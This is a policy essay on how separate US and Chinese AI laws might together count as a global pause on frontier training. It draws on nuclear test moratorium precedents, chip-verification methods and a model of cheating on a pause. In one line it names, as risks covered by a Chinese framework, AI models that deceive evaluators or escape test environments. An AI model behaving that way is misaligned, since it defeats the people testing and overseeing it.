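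### Global pauses that fail and partial ones that work

Under the two-power definition, a pause must cover at least two countries to count as global. A pause stops frontier progress for its whole length only if *L*/*r* exceeds *P* for every developer it leaves out. A pause can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Suppose the United States and China pause for five years but place no limits on chip exports and let researchers work wherever they like. This pause counts as global under the definition for all five years. But if a lab in a third country starts 12 months behind and advances at half the frontier's pre-pause speed, it reaches the frontier after two years and can spend the remaining three moving past it. To prevent this, the two countries would have to keep the lab below a fifth of the pre-pause speed or persuade its government to join.

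Suppose the United States is six months ahead of everyone else and pauses alone for three months. Even if China advanced as fast as the frontier did before the pause, it would still be three months behind the United States when the pause ended. Nobody would have advanced the frontier, even though the pause covered only one country and so wasn't global.

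## When separate national rules add up to one pause

Two national rules can count together as a global pause, but they will rarely cover the same work on the same dates. Anyone applying the two-power definition therefore needs a way to combine them.

The simplest way to combine separate national rules is to count only what both countries forbid. If American rules forbid the set of activities *U*(*t*) on day *t*, and Chinese rules forbid the set *C*(*t*), the joint pause that day is *U*(*t*) ∩ *C*(*t*), the activities in both sets. If the sets don't overlap, there is no global pause that day, however strict either country's rules are.

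### A dated example

Suppose the United States bans training runs above 10^26 operations from 1 March 2027 to 29 February 2028, and China bans runs above 10^25 from 1 September 2027 to 31 August 2028.

| Period | Length | American limit | Chinese limit | Runs that both countries forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March to 31 August 2027 | 184 days | 10^26 | None | None |
| 1 September 2027 to 29 February 2028 | 182 days | 10^26 | 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
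| 1 March to 31 August 2028 | 184 days | None | 10^25 | None |

Each law lasts 366 days, since both periods include 29 February 2028, but the joint pause lasts only the 182 days when both are in force. Adding the two periods together to get two years, or counting the 550 days on which at least one law is in force, would overstate its length. The joint pause also has the looser of the two limits, 10^26, because an American lab could still legally do a run of 5 × 10^25 that would be illegal in China.

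Two pauses in succession don't overlap. If the United States paused from January to June and China from July to December, one country would be pausing at any given time, but never both. Taking turns could even be worse than racing. If the payoffs in the earlier example are for half a year, each country gets 3 over the year from taking turns (3 for racing alone and 0 for pausing alone), compared with 4 if both race all year and 8 if both pause all year.

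The rules also have to cover the same kind of work. If the United States halted pretraining and China halted reinforcement learning, each country would have a pause on AI, but no activity would be illegal in both. Limits set in different units cause a similar problem. If the American limit were 10^26 operations and the Chinese limit 10^12 parameters, the joint pause would cover only models that exceeded both. American labs could still train enormous models for a short time, and Chinese labs could train smaller ones for as long as they liked.

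A slow training run could also continue legally through the 182 days. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would do about 6.3 × 10^25 operations in that time. An American lab could start on 1 September 2027, train every day of the joint pause, and pass 10^26 operations in June 2028, after the American law had expired. To prevent this, the law has to apply to the planned size of a run rather than the number of operations done so far.

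Conversely, rules can overlap even if no two labs stop on the same day. If both countries adopted Amodei's proposed waiting period between models, both would have a rule in force every day forbidding the same activity, though one lab's wait might end just before another's began. This would be a joint restriction, but closer to a slowdown than a pause.

### Enacted, binding and enforced

A law counts toward a joint pause only while it is in force. H.R. 10538 and its Senate counterpart, S. 5493, are still bills. Bills expire if they haven't passed by the end of a Congress, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January. Even if it passed, nobody could calculate its overlap with a Chinese law in advance, because the American pause would have no fixed end date and could end before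 the Chinese law took effect, leaving no overlap.

A rule should also be binding. A restriction qualifies under Manifold's moratorium question if it is "binding or enforced, not merely advisory", so an informal order that every company obeys could count. If Beijing privately told its labs to stop and they did, China itself would not count as covered, because no published rule would be in force. The pause might still cover China through its top labs, but outsiders would have trouble finding out that they had stopped.

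A legally binding rule may also be suspended. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban under a trade truce. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. Someone who read only the original ban would have thought those exports were illegal. A judge should count an AI law as not in force while it is suspended. If the United States suspended its law for 40 days in the middle of the 182-day overlap, the joint pause would last 142 days, split into two periods.

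Poor enforcement is harder to judge. If a lab secretly breaks the law, the law is still in force, so the pause can count as global even though it is failing. But if a government announces that it won't prosecute anyone, it has effectively suspended the law, and a judge should stop counting it. Manifold's question is stricter because it also requires real enforcement. That is sensible for a forecasting question, though it makes the answer depend more on the judge's opinion.

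### Thresholds, exemptions and length

The two countries' thresholds don't have to be equal, since the looser one is the threshold for the joint pause. A bigger worry is that equal thresholds can have unequal effects. A threshold of 10^26 operations might stop the next model at every top American lab while barely affecting a Chinese lab with fewer chips. One could instead require each country to set whatever threshold would stop its own labs from building a better model than their current best. This might be fairer, but anyone checking whether a country had done so would need to know its labs' plans, which labs keep secret. It seems better to use the published thresholds to decide whether the rules overlap, and to treat their effect on each country as a separate question.

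Exemptions for armed forces or state projects shrink the overlap between the two countries' rules. If the American law exempted the military and the Chinese law didn't, the joint pause would cover only civilian work. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill says that no "person or entity" may develop superintelligence, which doesn't settle whether the Pentagon could. Neither military seems likely to give up AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the two presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, which restricts how armed forces use AI but not what they build. An exemption that let an army train the world's best model should disqualify a pause from counting as global, because frontier development could move to the military, but a narrow exemption, such as one for adapting existing models,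 needn't.

The definition sets no minimum overlap, so two laws that were both in force for only a single day would count. Stating the length and scope of each pause is more informative than having a judge set a minimum, such as 30 days, which would exclude a 29-day overlap. For example, "a 182-day global pause on training runs above 10^26 operations" is harder to misunderstand than "a global pause".

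### Coincidence, response and tacit coordination

Rules can be legally separate without being independent of each other, and there are roughly three degrees of independence.

- In a coincidence, each country would have adopted its rule whatever the other did. The United States might halt training after an accident at an American lab while China halted it to save electricity.
- In a response, one country acts because of what the other has done. China might match an American ban six months later, or adopt one of its own because the American ban had made pausing less costly.
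- In tacit coordination, each country restrains itself in the expectation that the other will do the same, although they have agreed nothing. The nuclear powers' testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the usual precedent.

The example with dates fits any of the three. The six months between the two start dates may mean that China's law was a response, but the law could also have been in preparation for years.

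Governments respond to each other's rules. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 because of American tariffs. That response escalated a dispute, whereas a matching AI pause would require one country to copy the other's restraint.

Tacit coordination may become harder to recognize as the two governments talk more. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Suppose American officials mentioned at such a meeting that Congress was about to pass a ban, and China passed its own the next month. The two countries would have no agreement, but it would be odd to call their laws a coincidence.

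### Whether intent should matter

A judge could ask whether each country intended to stop AI development, or whether the two intended to act together. The case for requiring joint intent is that many people who ask about a global pause want to know whether rival governments can cooperate, and they would learn almost nothing about that from a coincidental overlap. The overlap might also end as soon as either country's own reason for its rule disappeared, and calling it a global pause could persuade campaigners that they had won a concession neither government had made.

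A prediction-market contract on tariffs shows how a test of joint intent works. The contract, reproduced in Orrery's *US x China tariff agreement by May 31?*, pays out if the United States and China reach a publicly announced mutual agreement over tariffs. Unilateral announcements don't count. If both countries lower tariffs, the contract pays out only if an "overwhelming consensus of credible reporting" confirms that the cuts are part of a mutual agreement. An agreement counts no matter when or whether it takes effect. The version that runs to the end of 2026, which ClearMarket has copied, uses nearly the same wording.

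The table compares this with the concurrent-rules test, as if that test applied to tariff cuts.

| Event | Tariff contract | Concurrent-rules test |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments announce a final agreement, but no tariff has changed | Yes | Not yet |
| Both cut tariffs under an agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Both cut tariffs on the same day, each for its own reasons | No | Yes |
| Only one cuts tariffs | No | No |

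In May 2025, the two answers would have differed for two days. According to IBFD's *US and China Agree to Temporary 90-Day Tariff Reduction* (2025), the governments announced on 12 May that they had agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days, but the cuts didn't take effect until 14 May. The American rate on Chinese goods was to fall from 145% to 30%, and the Chinese rate on American goods from 125% to 10%.

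Orrery's *US x China tariff agreement by June 30?* (2026) gave a price of 26% on 28 May 2026, on the prediction market Polymarket. The contract's wording suits a question about a deal, but the price leaves out any chance that the two countries make matching tariff cuts without one. The Metaculus forecast of a US–China agreement on AI likewise leaves out matching national rules adopted without an agreement.

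The first argument against requiring intent is that intent is hard to determine. A legislature has hundreds of members, who vote for different reasons. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would halt construction until Congress passed laws on AI safety, job losses, electricity bills, the environment and union labor. Nobody could say which of these was the real purpose.

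Governments may also hide their intentions. In September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", while China's Foreign Ministry responded to calls for a slowdown by criticizing threat narratives and confrontation, as The Indian Express reported. Either government would be embarrassed to admit that it was restraining its labs in concert with the other. Both might insist that they were acting for domestic reasons, and a judge who believed them would miss tacit coordination even though it had worked.

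On balance, intent shouldn't matter to whether separate rules count as a global pause. The same training runs stop either way, and a judge can check the laws and their dates. Intent is still worth reporting because it may help predict what happens next.

### Rules that wait for each other

Many people would support a pause only if others joined. S. 4214 cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2026 that he would support one if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. A pause can't begin if everyone takes this position and waits, even though it is reasonable for any one person.

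The same thing can happen with laws. Suppose the American and Chinese legislatures each pass a ban that takes effect the day after the other country's ban is in force. Neither ban is in force on the first day, so neither can start on the second day or any later one, and the pause never begins.

Slightly different wording makes the laws ambiguous instead. If each ban applies on any day when the other applies, the texts are consistent with both bans applying or with neither applying. A lab that wanted to keep training would argue that neither applies.

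A common start date solves this if each law depends on whether the other country has enacted a ban rather than on whether that ban is already in force. Each ban could start on 1 September 2027 if the other country had enacted a matching one by 1 August. Congress and the Chinese legislature could each meet that condition without waiting for the other's ban to start. The Paris Agreement worked similarly, because it counted the countries that had joined and then took effect for all of them thirty days later.

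Mutual certification is more flexible because nobody has to guess the start date when drafting the laws. Each government certifies that the other has enacted a suitable ban and is ready to enforce it, and both bans start a fixed time after the later certificate. If Washington certified the Chinese law on 3 June, Beijing certified the American one on 20 June, and the fixed time was 30 days, both bans would start on 20 July. However, either government could block the pause by refusing to certify. The governments might be able to send the certificates through the new channel for AI incidents, though they intended it for emergencies.

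| When the American ban starts | When the Chinese ban starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Once the Chinese ban is in force | Once the American ban is in force | Neither starts |
| On 1 September, whatever China does | Once the American ban is in force | Both start, America's first |
| On 1 September, if China has enacted its ban by 1 August | On 1 September, if the US has enacted its ban by 1 August | Both start together |
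| 30 days after the later certificate | 30 days after the later certificate | Both start together |

In the second row, the United States takes the risk of pausing alone. It could limit that risk by making its ban expire after, say, 60 days unless China's had started. For a country with a lead of several months, a 60-day delay might be a small loss compared with never starting a pause.

Conditions can also cause trouble after the bans have started. If each ban applies only while the other does, a court that suspended the American ban for one day would switch off the Chinese ban too. When the court lifted the suspension, neither ban could restart, because each would be waiting for the other. A grace period of a few weeks would prevent this. A shared end date would also help, since neither country would have to keep pausing after the other had finished. The two governments' trade truce already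 has one. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the truce runs until 10 January 2027.

The U.S. Senate bill depends on foreign law in a different way. Its halt on data center construction would begin on the day of enactment regardless of what other countries did, so there would be no deadlock. But the bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country that did not have "in effect" laws comparable to those that would end the American halt. China therefore could not get chips just by halting data center construction. It would need comparable laws on safety reviews before release, workers' share of the gains, and the effects of data centers, even though the United States would not yet have such laws itself. If the bill is meant to encourage other countries to match the halt, it should allow exports to those that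 do.

### AI laws already in force

Several AI laws already overlap, which raises the question of whether they amount to a pause. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services are also binding.

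China's rules come closest to regulating training. Poe Zhao, a China tech analyst, told The Indian Express that they cover how companies handle and label training data, and let regulators inspect data and algorithms. Some companies must also pass a security assessment before launch. But these duties apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. A lab that trained a model only for its own researchers might fall outside them, and just publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service.

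China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 deals more directly with frontier risks, including models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is technical committee guidance that isn't legally enforceable, so it would fail the binding test even if it recommended a pause.

| Rule | In force? | Binding? | Does it halt frontier training? |
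|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes | Yes | No |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Published as guidance | No | No |
| H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 | No | If enacted | Yes, at or above 10^25 operations |
| S. 4214 | No | If enacted | No, only data center construction |

The three binding laws set conditions on AI companies but don't order them all to stop. In 2026, Mistral released a new model under the EU's rules, Moonshot released Kimi K3 under China's, and OpenAI, based in California, released Astra. A regulator might delay or block a particular product, but that would not be a general halt on training. The US federal government has moved further from such a halt. The Standard reports that Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

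So these laws overlap almost completely in time, but there are still essentially no training runs that both American and Chinese law forbid. Counting Europe's law wouldn't change that, because a pause has to cover both leading countries.

A law that orders a halt only after a model fails a safety test would be harder to classify. If the United States and China both had such a law, they would forbid further work on models that failed, but nobody would stop if every model passed. Until a model failed, the two laws could reasonably be called a global rule for pausing, but not a global pause on AI development.

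### The Texas data center halt

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking to connect to the state's power grid (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). In response, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, paused its first group study of large power users and stopped approving power for data centers and crypto mines of 75 megawatts or more.

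Abbott's reasons were the grid, water supplies and local communities. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reported that data centers made up about 90% of the 474 gigawatts of new power requests, while the grid's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. The order covered cloud storage and crypto mining as well as AI.

The Texas order doesn't count as a global pause because it covered one state and restricted only new power connections. Existing data centers kept running, so a lab could continue training in Texas. The order may also not have applied to about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to data centers that generated their own power. Abbott wasn't trying to pause AI, but that doesn't rule the order out, since a law that banned frontier training to save electricity would stop the same runs as one that banned it for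 safety.

It was difficult to work out when the original halt ended. Abbott had added a second halt on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. The agency was issuing them again by 16 November, and a widely shared story reported that Texas had lifted its freeze on more than 1,800 projects. But The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the original halt. A judge who relied on the story would have mistaken the end of the permit halt for the end of the original one. Similar confusion seems likely with national AI rules, which several agencies might enforce.

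Suppose instead that Congress passed S. 4214 and China halted large data centers because its grid was overloaded. Both leading countries would be covered, and the motives still wouldn't matter. The Senate bill applies to any site used for AI at scale, and to sites above 20 megawatts with certain equipment. If China's halt began at 75 megawatts, a 50-megawatt AI data center would be illegal to build only in the United States. Together, the two rules would create a global pause on building AI data centers of 75 megawatts or more. That might slow frontier development in later years but wouldn't pause it, because labs could train new models on the chips they already had.

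### A law in one country and pledges in the other

A mixed case is plausible, since one government might act while the other leaves the decision to its labs. Suppose China bans training runs above 10^26 operations for the first half of 2027. Congress does nothing, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each promise to halt such runs for about three months.

The phrase "countries or their top labs" should allow the two sides to be covered in different ways, because a Chinese law and a halt by the top American labs can stop the same frontier work as two laws. The dates of such a pause need more care, since the American side is covered only while every lab on the list has stopped.

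| Who pauses | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| China, by law | 1 January 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
| xAI | 16 December 2026 | 15 March 2027 |
| Anthropic | 1 January 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| OpenAI | 1 February 2027 | 30 April 2027 |
| Google | 15 February 2027 | 15 May 2027 |

All five labs' pauses overlap only from 15 February to 15 March, or 29 days. Adding another lab could shorten this overlap but not lengthen it. Labs that want their promises to count as one pause should therefore agree on dates, although competition law may make them cautious about doing so.

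Real promises are usually less definite. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Meta as saying in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology became too dangerous and they lacked safeguards. A judge would first have to decide whether those conditions had been met. Anthropic's current delay in training its next model is an actual halt, but it has no fixed end. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), the company will extend the delay if progress on safety or security is unsatisfactory by January, so its overlap with any other pause would be clear only afterwards.

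The American labs could also resume overnight, while a Chinese lab would break the law by doing so. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* calls a slowdown confined to American labs a "unilateral handicap". In this case, China could easily be the one handicapped.

The mixed case, a Chinese ban alongside promises from American labs, should count under the concurrent-rules test only if something makes those promises binding, such as a contract with real penalties. Without that, all the top labs may well have stopped, and the halt can still cover the American side until they resume. But it would be more accurate to report a Chinese ban and a voluntary American halt than two sets of rules in force. Beijing would probably want at least a contract before it passed the law.

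## Whether separate rules would last without an agreement

Two national laws can count as a global pause while both are in force, even if one lapses a week later. The two-power definition doesn't cover how long such a pause would last. The best evidence on that comes from nuclear weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union twice restrained themselves through separate announcements.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

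On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same. It had just finished an unusually intensive series of tests. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), Eisenhower complained that the fine print of the promise allowed the Soviet Union to test again if the United States went ahead with a series it had already announced.

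That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether outsiders could detect a secret test. According to an article in *Populo Volume 2 Issue 2*, they agreed on a worldwide network of 180 control posts, which they thought would detect any explosion above five kilotons. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) then offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would extend the halt one year at a time if the inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress.

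Both sides hurried to finish their tests before the talks opened on 31 October. The United States and Britain then stopped, but the Soviet Union carried on for a few more days. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its offer, though he would continue the halt "for the time being". After its tests in early November, the Soviet Union did not test again for almost three years. If the American halt had ended automatically when the Soviet Union kept testing, as a mutually conditional law might, the moratorium would have failed in its first week.

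The United States continued its halt on nuclear testing for 20 months after its promise to halt expired. In late 1959, Secretary of State Christian Herter privately suggested thinking of the moratorium as continuing week to week, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. Eisenhower then announced, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, that it would expire on 31 December. After that, the United States considered itself free to test but promised to announce its intention first. That promise was its only commitment during the 20 months.

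France, which had not promised to stop nuclear testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union did not immediately resume their own tests. But France's first test came nearly 15 years after America's, so it posed little threat to either country's lead. The leaders in AI would find it much harder to ignore a developer 13 months behind them.

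The control posts might have reassured both sides, but nobody built them. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy's advisers feared that the Soviet Union was testing secretly underground, and a July 1961 poll found that Americans favored new tests by two to one. Eisenhower and Kennedy both came under pressure to allow tests of small battlefield weapons (National Security Archive, 2003).

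The Soviet Union ended the moratorium first. It announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume testing, exploded a bomb the next day, and carried out 31 tests in three months. Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over Germany, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. But in an American record from the time, *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a Dr. Scoville estimated that the Soviet Union had been organizing the series since the spring and working hard on new designs since 1958.

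Kennedy responded on 5 September by ordering underground tests to resume (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*), and the first American test followed ten days later. In 1963 he was willing to postpone some tests during talks, but he ruled out "again accepting an indefinite moratorium" (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). That August, the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space. It still allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect.

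The moratorium lasted about 34 months without inspectors, longer than one might have expected after its first week. It ended with roughly a day's notice, and the side that had prepared gained a head start.

### The reductions of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev promised to do much the same and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush and Boris Yeltsin announced further cuts in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

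These promises were not part of a treaty and gave neither side a right to count the other's warheads. The United States completed its withdrawals of ground-launched weapons in 1992. Russia reported large cuts too, but American officials later accused it of leaving some unfinished, and outsiders couldn't check the claims.

| | Moratorium, 1958–1961 | Reductions, 1991–1992 |
|---|---|---|
| What each side promised | To stop nuclear tests, at first for a year | To withdraw or destroy many short-range weapons |
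| What the other could check | Large explosions, using its own instruments | Some movements of weapons, but not warhead numbers |
| How it ended | The Soviet Union resumed testing after a day's notice | No formal end, but a dispute over whether Russia had finished |

The reductions are a weaker precedent for an AI pause than they look. Both governments gave up weapons they had less use for as the Cold War ended, and Moscow had its own reasons to gather up warheads while the Soviet Union was breaking apart. Under a pause, labs would have to stop the work they value most. A pause would also be easier to reverse than the destruction of a warhead, because a paused lab keeps its chips and staff and could restart quickly.

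Nuclear testing since 1996 is a more encouraging case. The United States, Russia and China each went more than 25 years without an announced test explosion, even though the test-ban treaty never entered into force. But all three had signed it, and its monitoring stations were already running, so their restraint had more support than separate promises alone would have given it.

### What separate rules gain and lose

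The strongest argument for separate rules is speed. Eisenhower's halt to nuclear testing began ten weeks after he offered it, and Gorbachev took eight days to answer Bush's 1991 nuclear arms cuts. The United States and the Soviet Union spent nine years negotiating START, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. American treaties also need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

This advantage may be smaller for AI. Eisenhower and Bush were giving orders to their own government, but halting private companies would probably require a law, which both houses of Congress would have to pass. A president could perhaps move faster using existing powers. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reported in July that American officials had turned export controls into a de facto licensing system for releasing AI models. China was moving toward requiring its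 most capable models to be closed. Each government feared that the other would use its models for cyberattacks, so the two were arriving at similar restrictions without an agreement. The restrictions covered release rather than training, so they weren't a pause.

With separate rules, each government can also write its own rule to suit its industry, keep foreign inspectors out and deny having made a concession. A leader who would never sign a treaty with a rival might accept a domestic law with the same effect.

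Without an agreement, the two countries have no accepted way to settle disputes about what their rules allow. Both might ban training runs above 10^26 operations, for example, but disagree about whether a lab may do two runs of 6 × 10^25 and combine the results. A similar gap existed in 1959, when Eisenhower said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue during the nuclear test moratorium. Each country can also end its pause whenever it likes, and the two may have different conditions for restarting. The United States might wait for a new regulator to open, while China waits for evidence that the models are safe. The joint pause would end as soon as either condition was met.

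The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that talks on AI require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. This seems right about starting a pause, but interests can change during it. A quarrel over Berlin helped end the nuclear test moratorium, and a quarrel over Taiwan could help end an AI pause even if neither government's views on AI had changed.

### What inspectors could check

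Verification would probably be the biggest thing an agreement added. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for one government to check where another country's AI chips are, whether known chips are taking part in a large training run, and whether the model that inspectors test is the one the developer uses.

Locating chips is the easiest of these. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. New chips could instead prove their location remotely by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the reply time limits how far away a chip can be. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret identification key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

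Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A data center could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of that work in a facility that both countries trusted. If the register accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would be left for a forbidden run. A country could cheat by spreading a run across many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers.

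One promising solution is to restrict the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves, but only slowly with anything outside the group. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but they couldn't efficiently join a training run spread over thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access. They also discuss attaching a tamper-proof processor to each chip to compare the chip's memory with the work the data center declared. One version might take less than two years to design and test and could work with existing chips.

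Inspectors could check a model's identity by running agreed tests inside secure hardware that keeps the model's contents secret. But existing chips may not resist a determined government, and passing today's tests doesn't prove that a model is safe.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that, with enough political will, governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. The vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research first, but until then physical access can often substitute for better technology.

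Compliance with separate rules would be hard to verify, because the methods that work today mostly require permission to enter the other country's data centers. Without that permission, a government would have to rely on satellites, spies, whistleblowers and records of chip sales. A country could invite foreign inspectors under its own law, but it would presumably want its own inspectors to get the same access abroad. If the other country accepted, the two would in effect have an agreement.

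### Deciding when to stop

Agreements also help with exit, though the precedents are mixed. Finke, who recommends four months' notice before withdrawal, compares how arms control and environmental treaties end. None of these treaties sets a goal that would end it once met. Most of their exit rules instead cover countries that want to leave early.

| Commitment | Planned length | Notice to leave | What happened |
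|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years or so | Two years | Japan gave notice |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | One year, then open-ended | No fixed period | The Soviet Union gave about a day |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to five more | Three months | Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty later expired |
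| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |

As the table suggests, an agreement can't make a powerful country stay. But it usually gives the others months of notice before a country leaves, unless that country breaks the rules. Finke notes that several parties to the naval treaty broke its rules. With separate AI laws, the only warning might be a repeal vote, or a decree that took effect the same day.

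Finke distinguishes ending an agreement from relaxing it, for example by raising a limit on training compute in steps. It is hard to choose a condition for either that is both accurate and easy to check. A fixed end date is easy to check but has little to do with whether AI has become safer. Progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI, would be a better measure, but governments could argue endlessly about whether there had been enough. Counting AI accidents seems more objective, but someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause them on purpose.

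Finke therefore proposes postponing the choice through a five-year agreement that creates an organization to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members can't agree on those conditions after five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it. This seems sensible, because governments don't yet know enough to write a good test for restarting. Two separate laws could set the same five-year term, but they couldn't create a body that both governments would listen to.

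### Why a long pause gets harder to keep

Even an agreement with inspectors may weaken over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it, and asks how much time the leader would have to respond if the follower secretly resumed development.

In the model, the follower improves both through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. It accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the follower gets closer and has less left to learn. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, it would take the following number of months to catch a leader that had halted:

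*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is how many times faster diffusion is than the follower's own research when the leader halts. When *u* is about 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lag. Gan's full model also lets research speed up over time, and Gan sets its numbers so that a six-month lag takes 12 months to close. (The earlier model of outsiders gives the same 12 months if they move at half the frontier's old speed.)

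If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but Gan assumes that each country's computing power still doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has the same distance to cover as on the first day but four times the research capacity, so it reaches the halted frontier in less than half the time.

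To work out whether a pause would survive this, Gan assigns illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 1 if both race and 2.5, before the cost of monitoring, if both pause. If one cheats while the other stays paused, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Racing alone is therefore a country's best outcome, as in the harsher version of the two-player example.

If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts, and both countries are back in a race worth 1. Cheating is no better than pausing if the chance of discovery in time is at least 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the value of pausing. As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to reach that 32%. In the table, a discovery rate of 0.032 a month means inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a secret program.

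| Month in which cheating starts | Months to reach the halted frontier | Discovery rate needed, per month | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, a pause with enough monitoring to deter cheating is worth less to both countries than racing, so both would refuse it. The pause becomes worth less than the race at month 18.9, when the follower needs about 6.9 months to catch up. Changing one assumption at a time moves that date considerably.

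| Change | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| A country needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The countries start level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

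Gan compares these results with Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a US–China pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause would last 60 months, well past every date in the table. The dates were calculated for a planned 36-month pause, but planning a longer one wouldn't help much. In a version of the model with slower AI progress, doubling the planned length to 72 months left the crossover at about month 19. For a five-year pause to last, monitoring would have to become cheaper or faster over time, or the gains from pausing would have to grow.

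Another option is to stop adding chips. In Gan's model, if research capacity stopped growing when the pause began, catching up would take the same time however long the pause had lasted, and that time would be more than 13 months. A five-year agreement should therefore probably limit the stock of AI chips as well as their use. But better training methods would also shorten the catch-up time, so research would need limits too, and these are much harder to enforce.

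The exact dates are unreliable as forecasts. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the monitoring cost is also invented. The conclusion that a growing stock of chips leaves less time to respond is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the payoffs.

The model may overstate the appeal of cheating, because it counts overtaking the paused leader as a strategic victory. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A follower that cared only about building that AI first would gain little from cheating.

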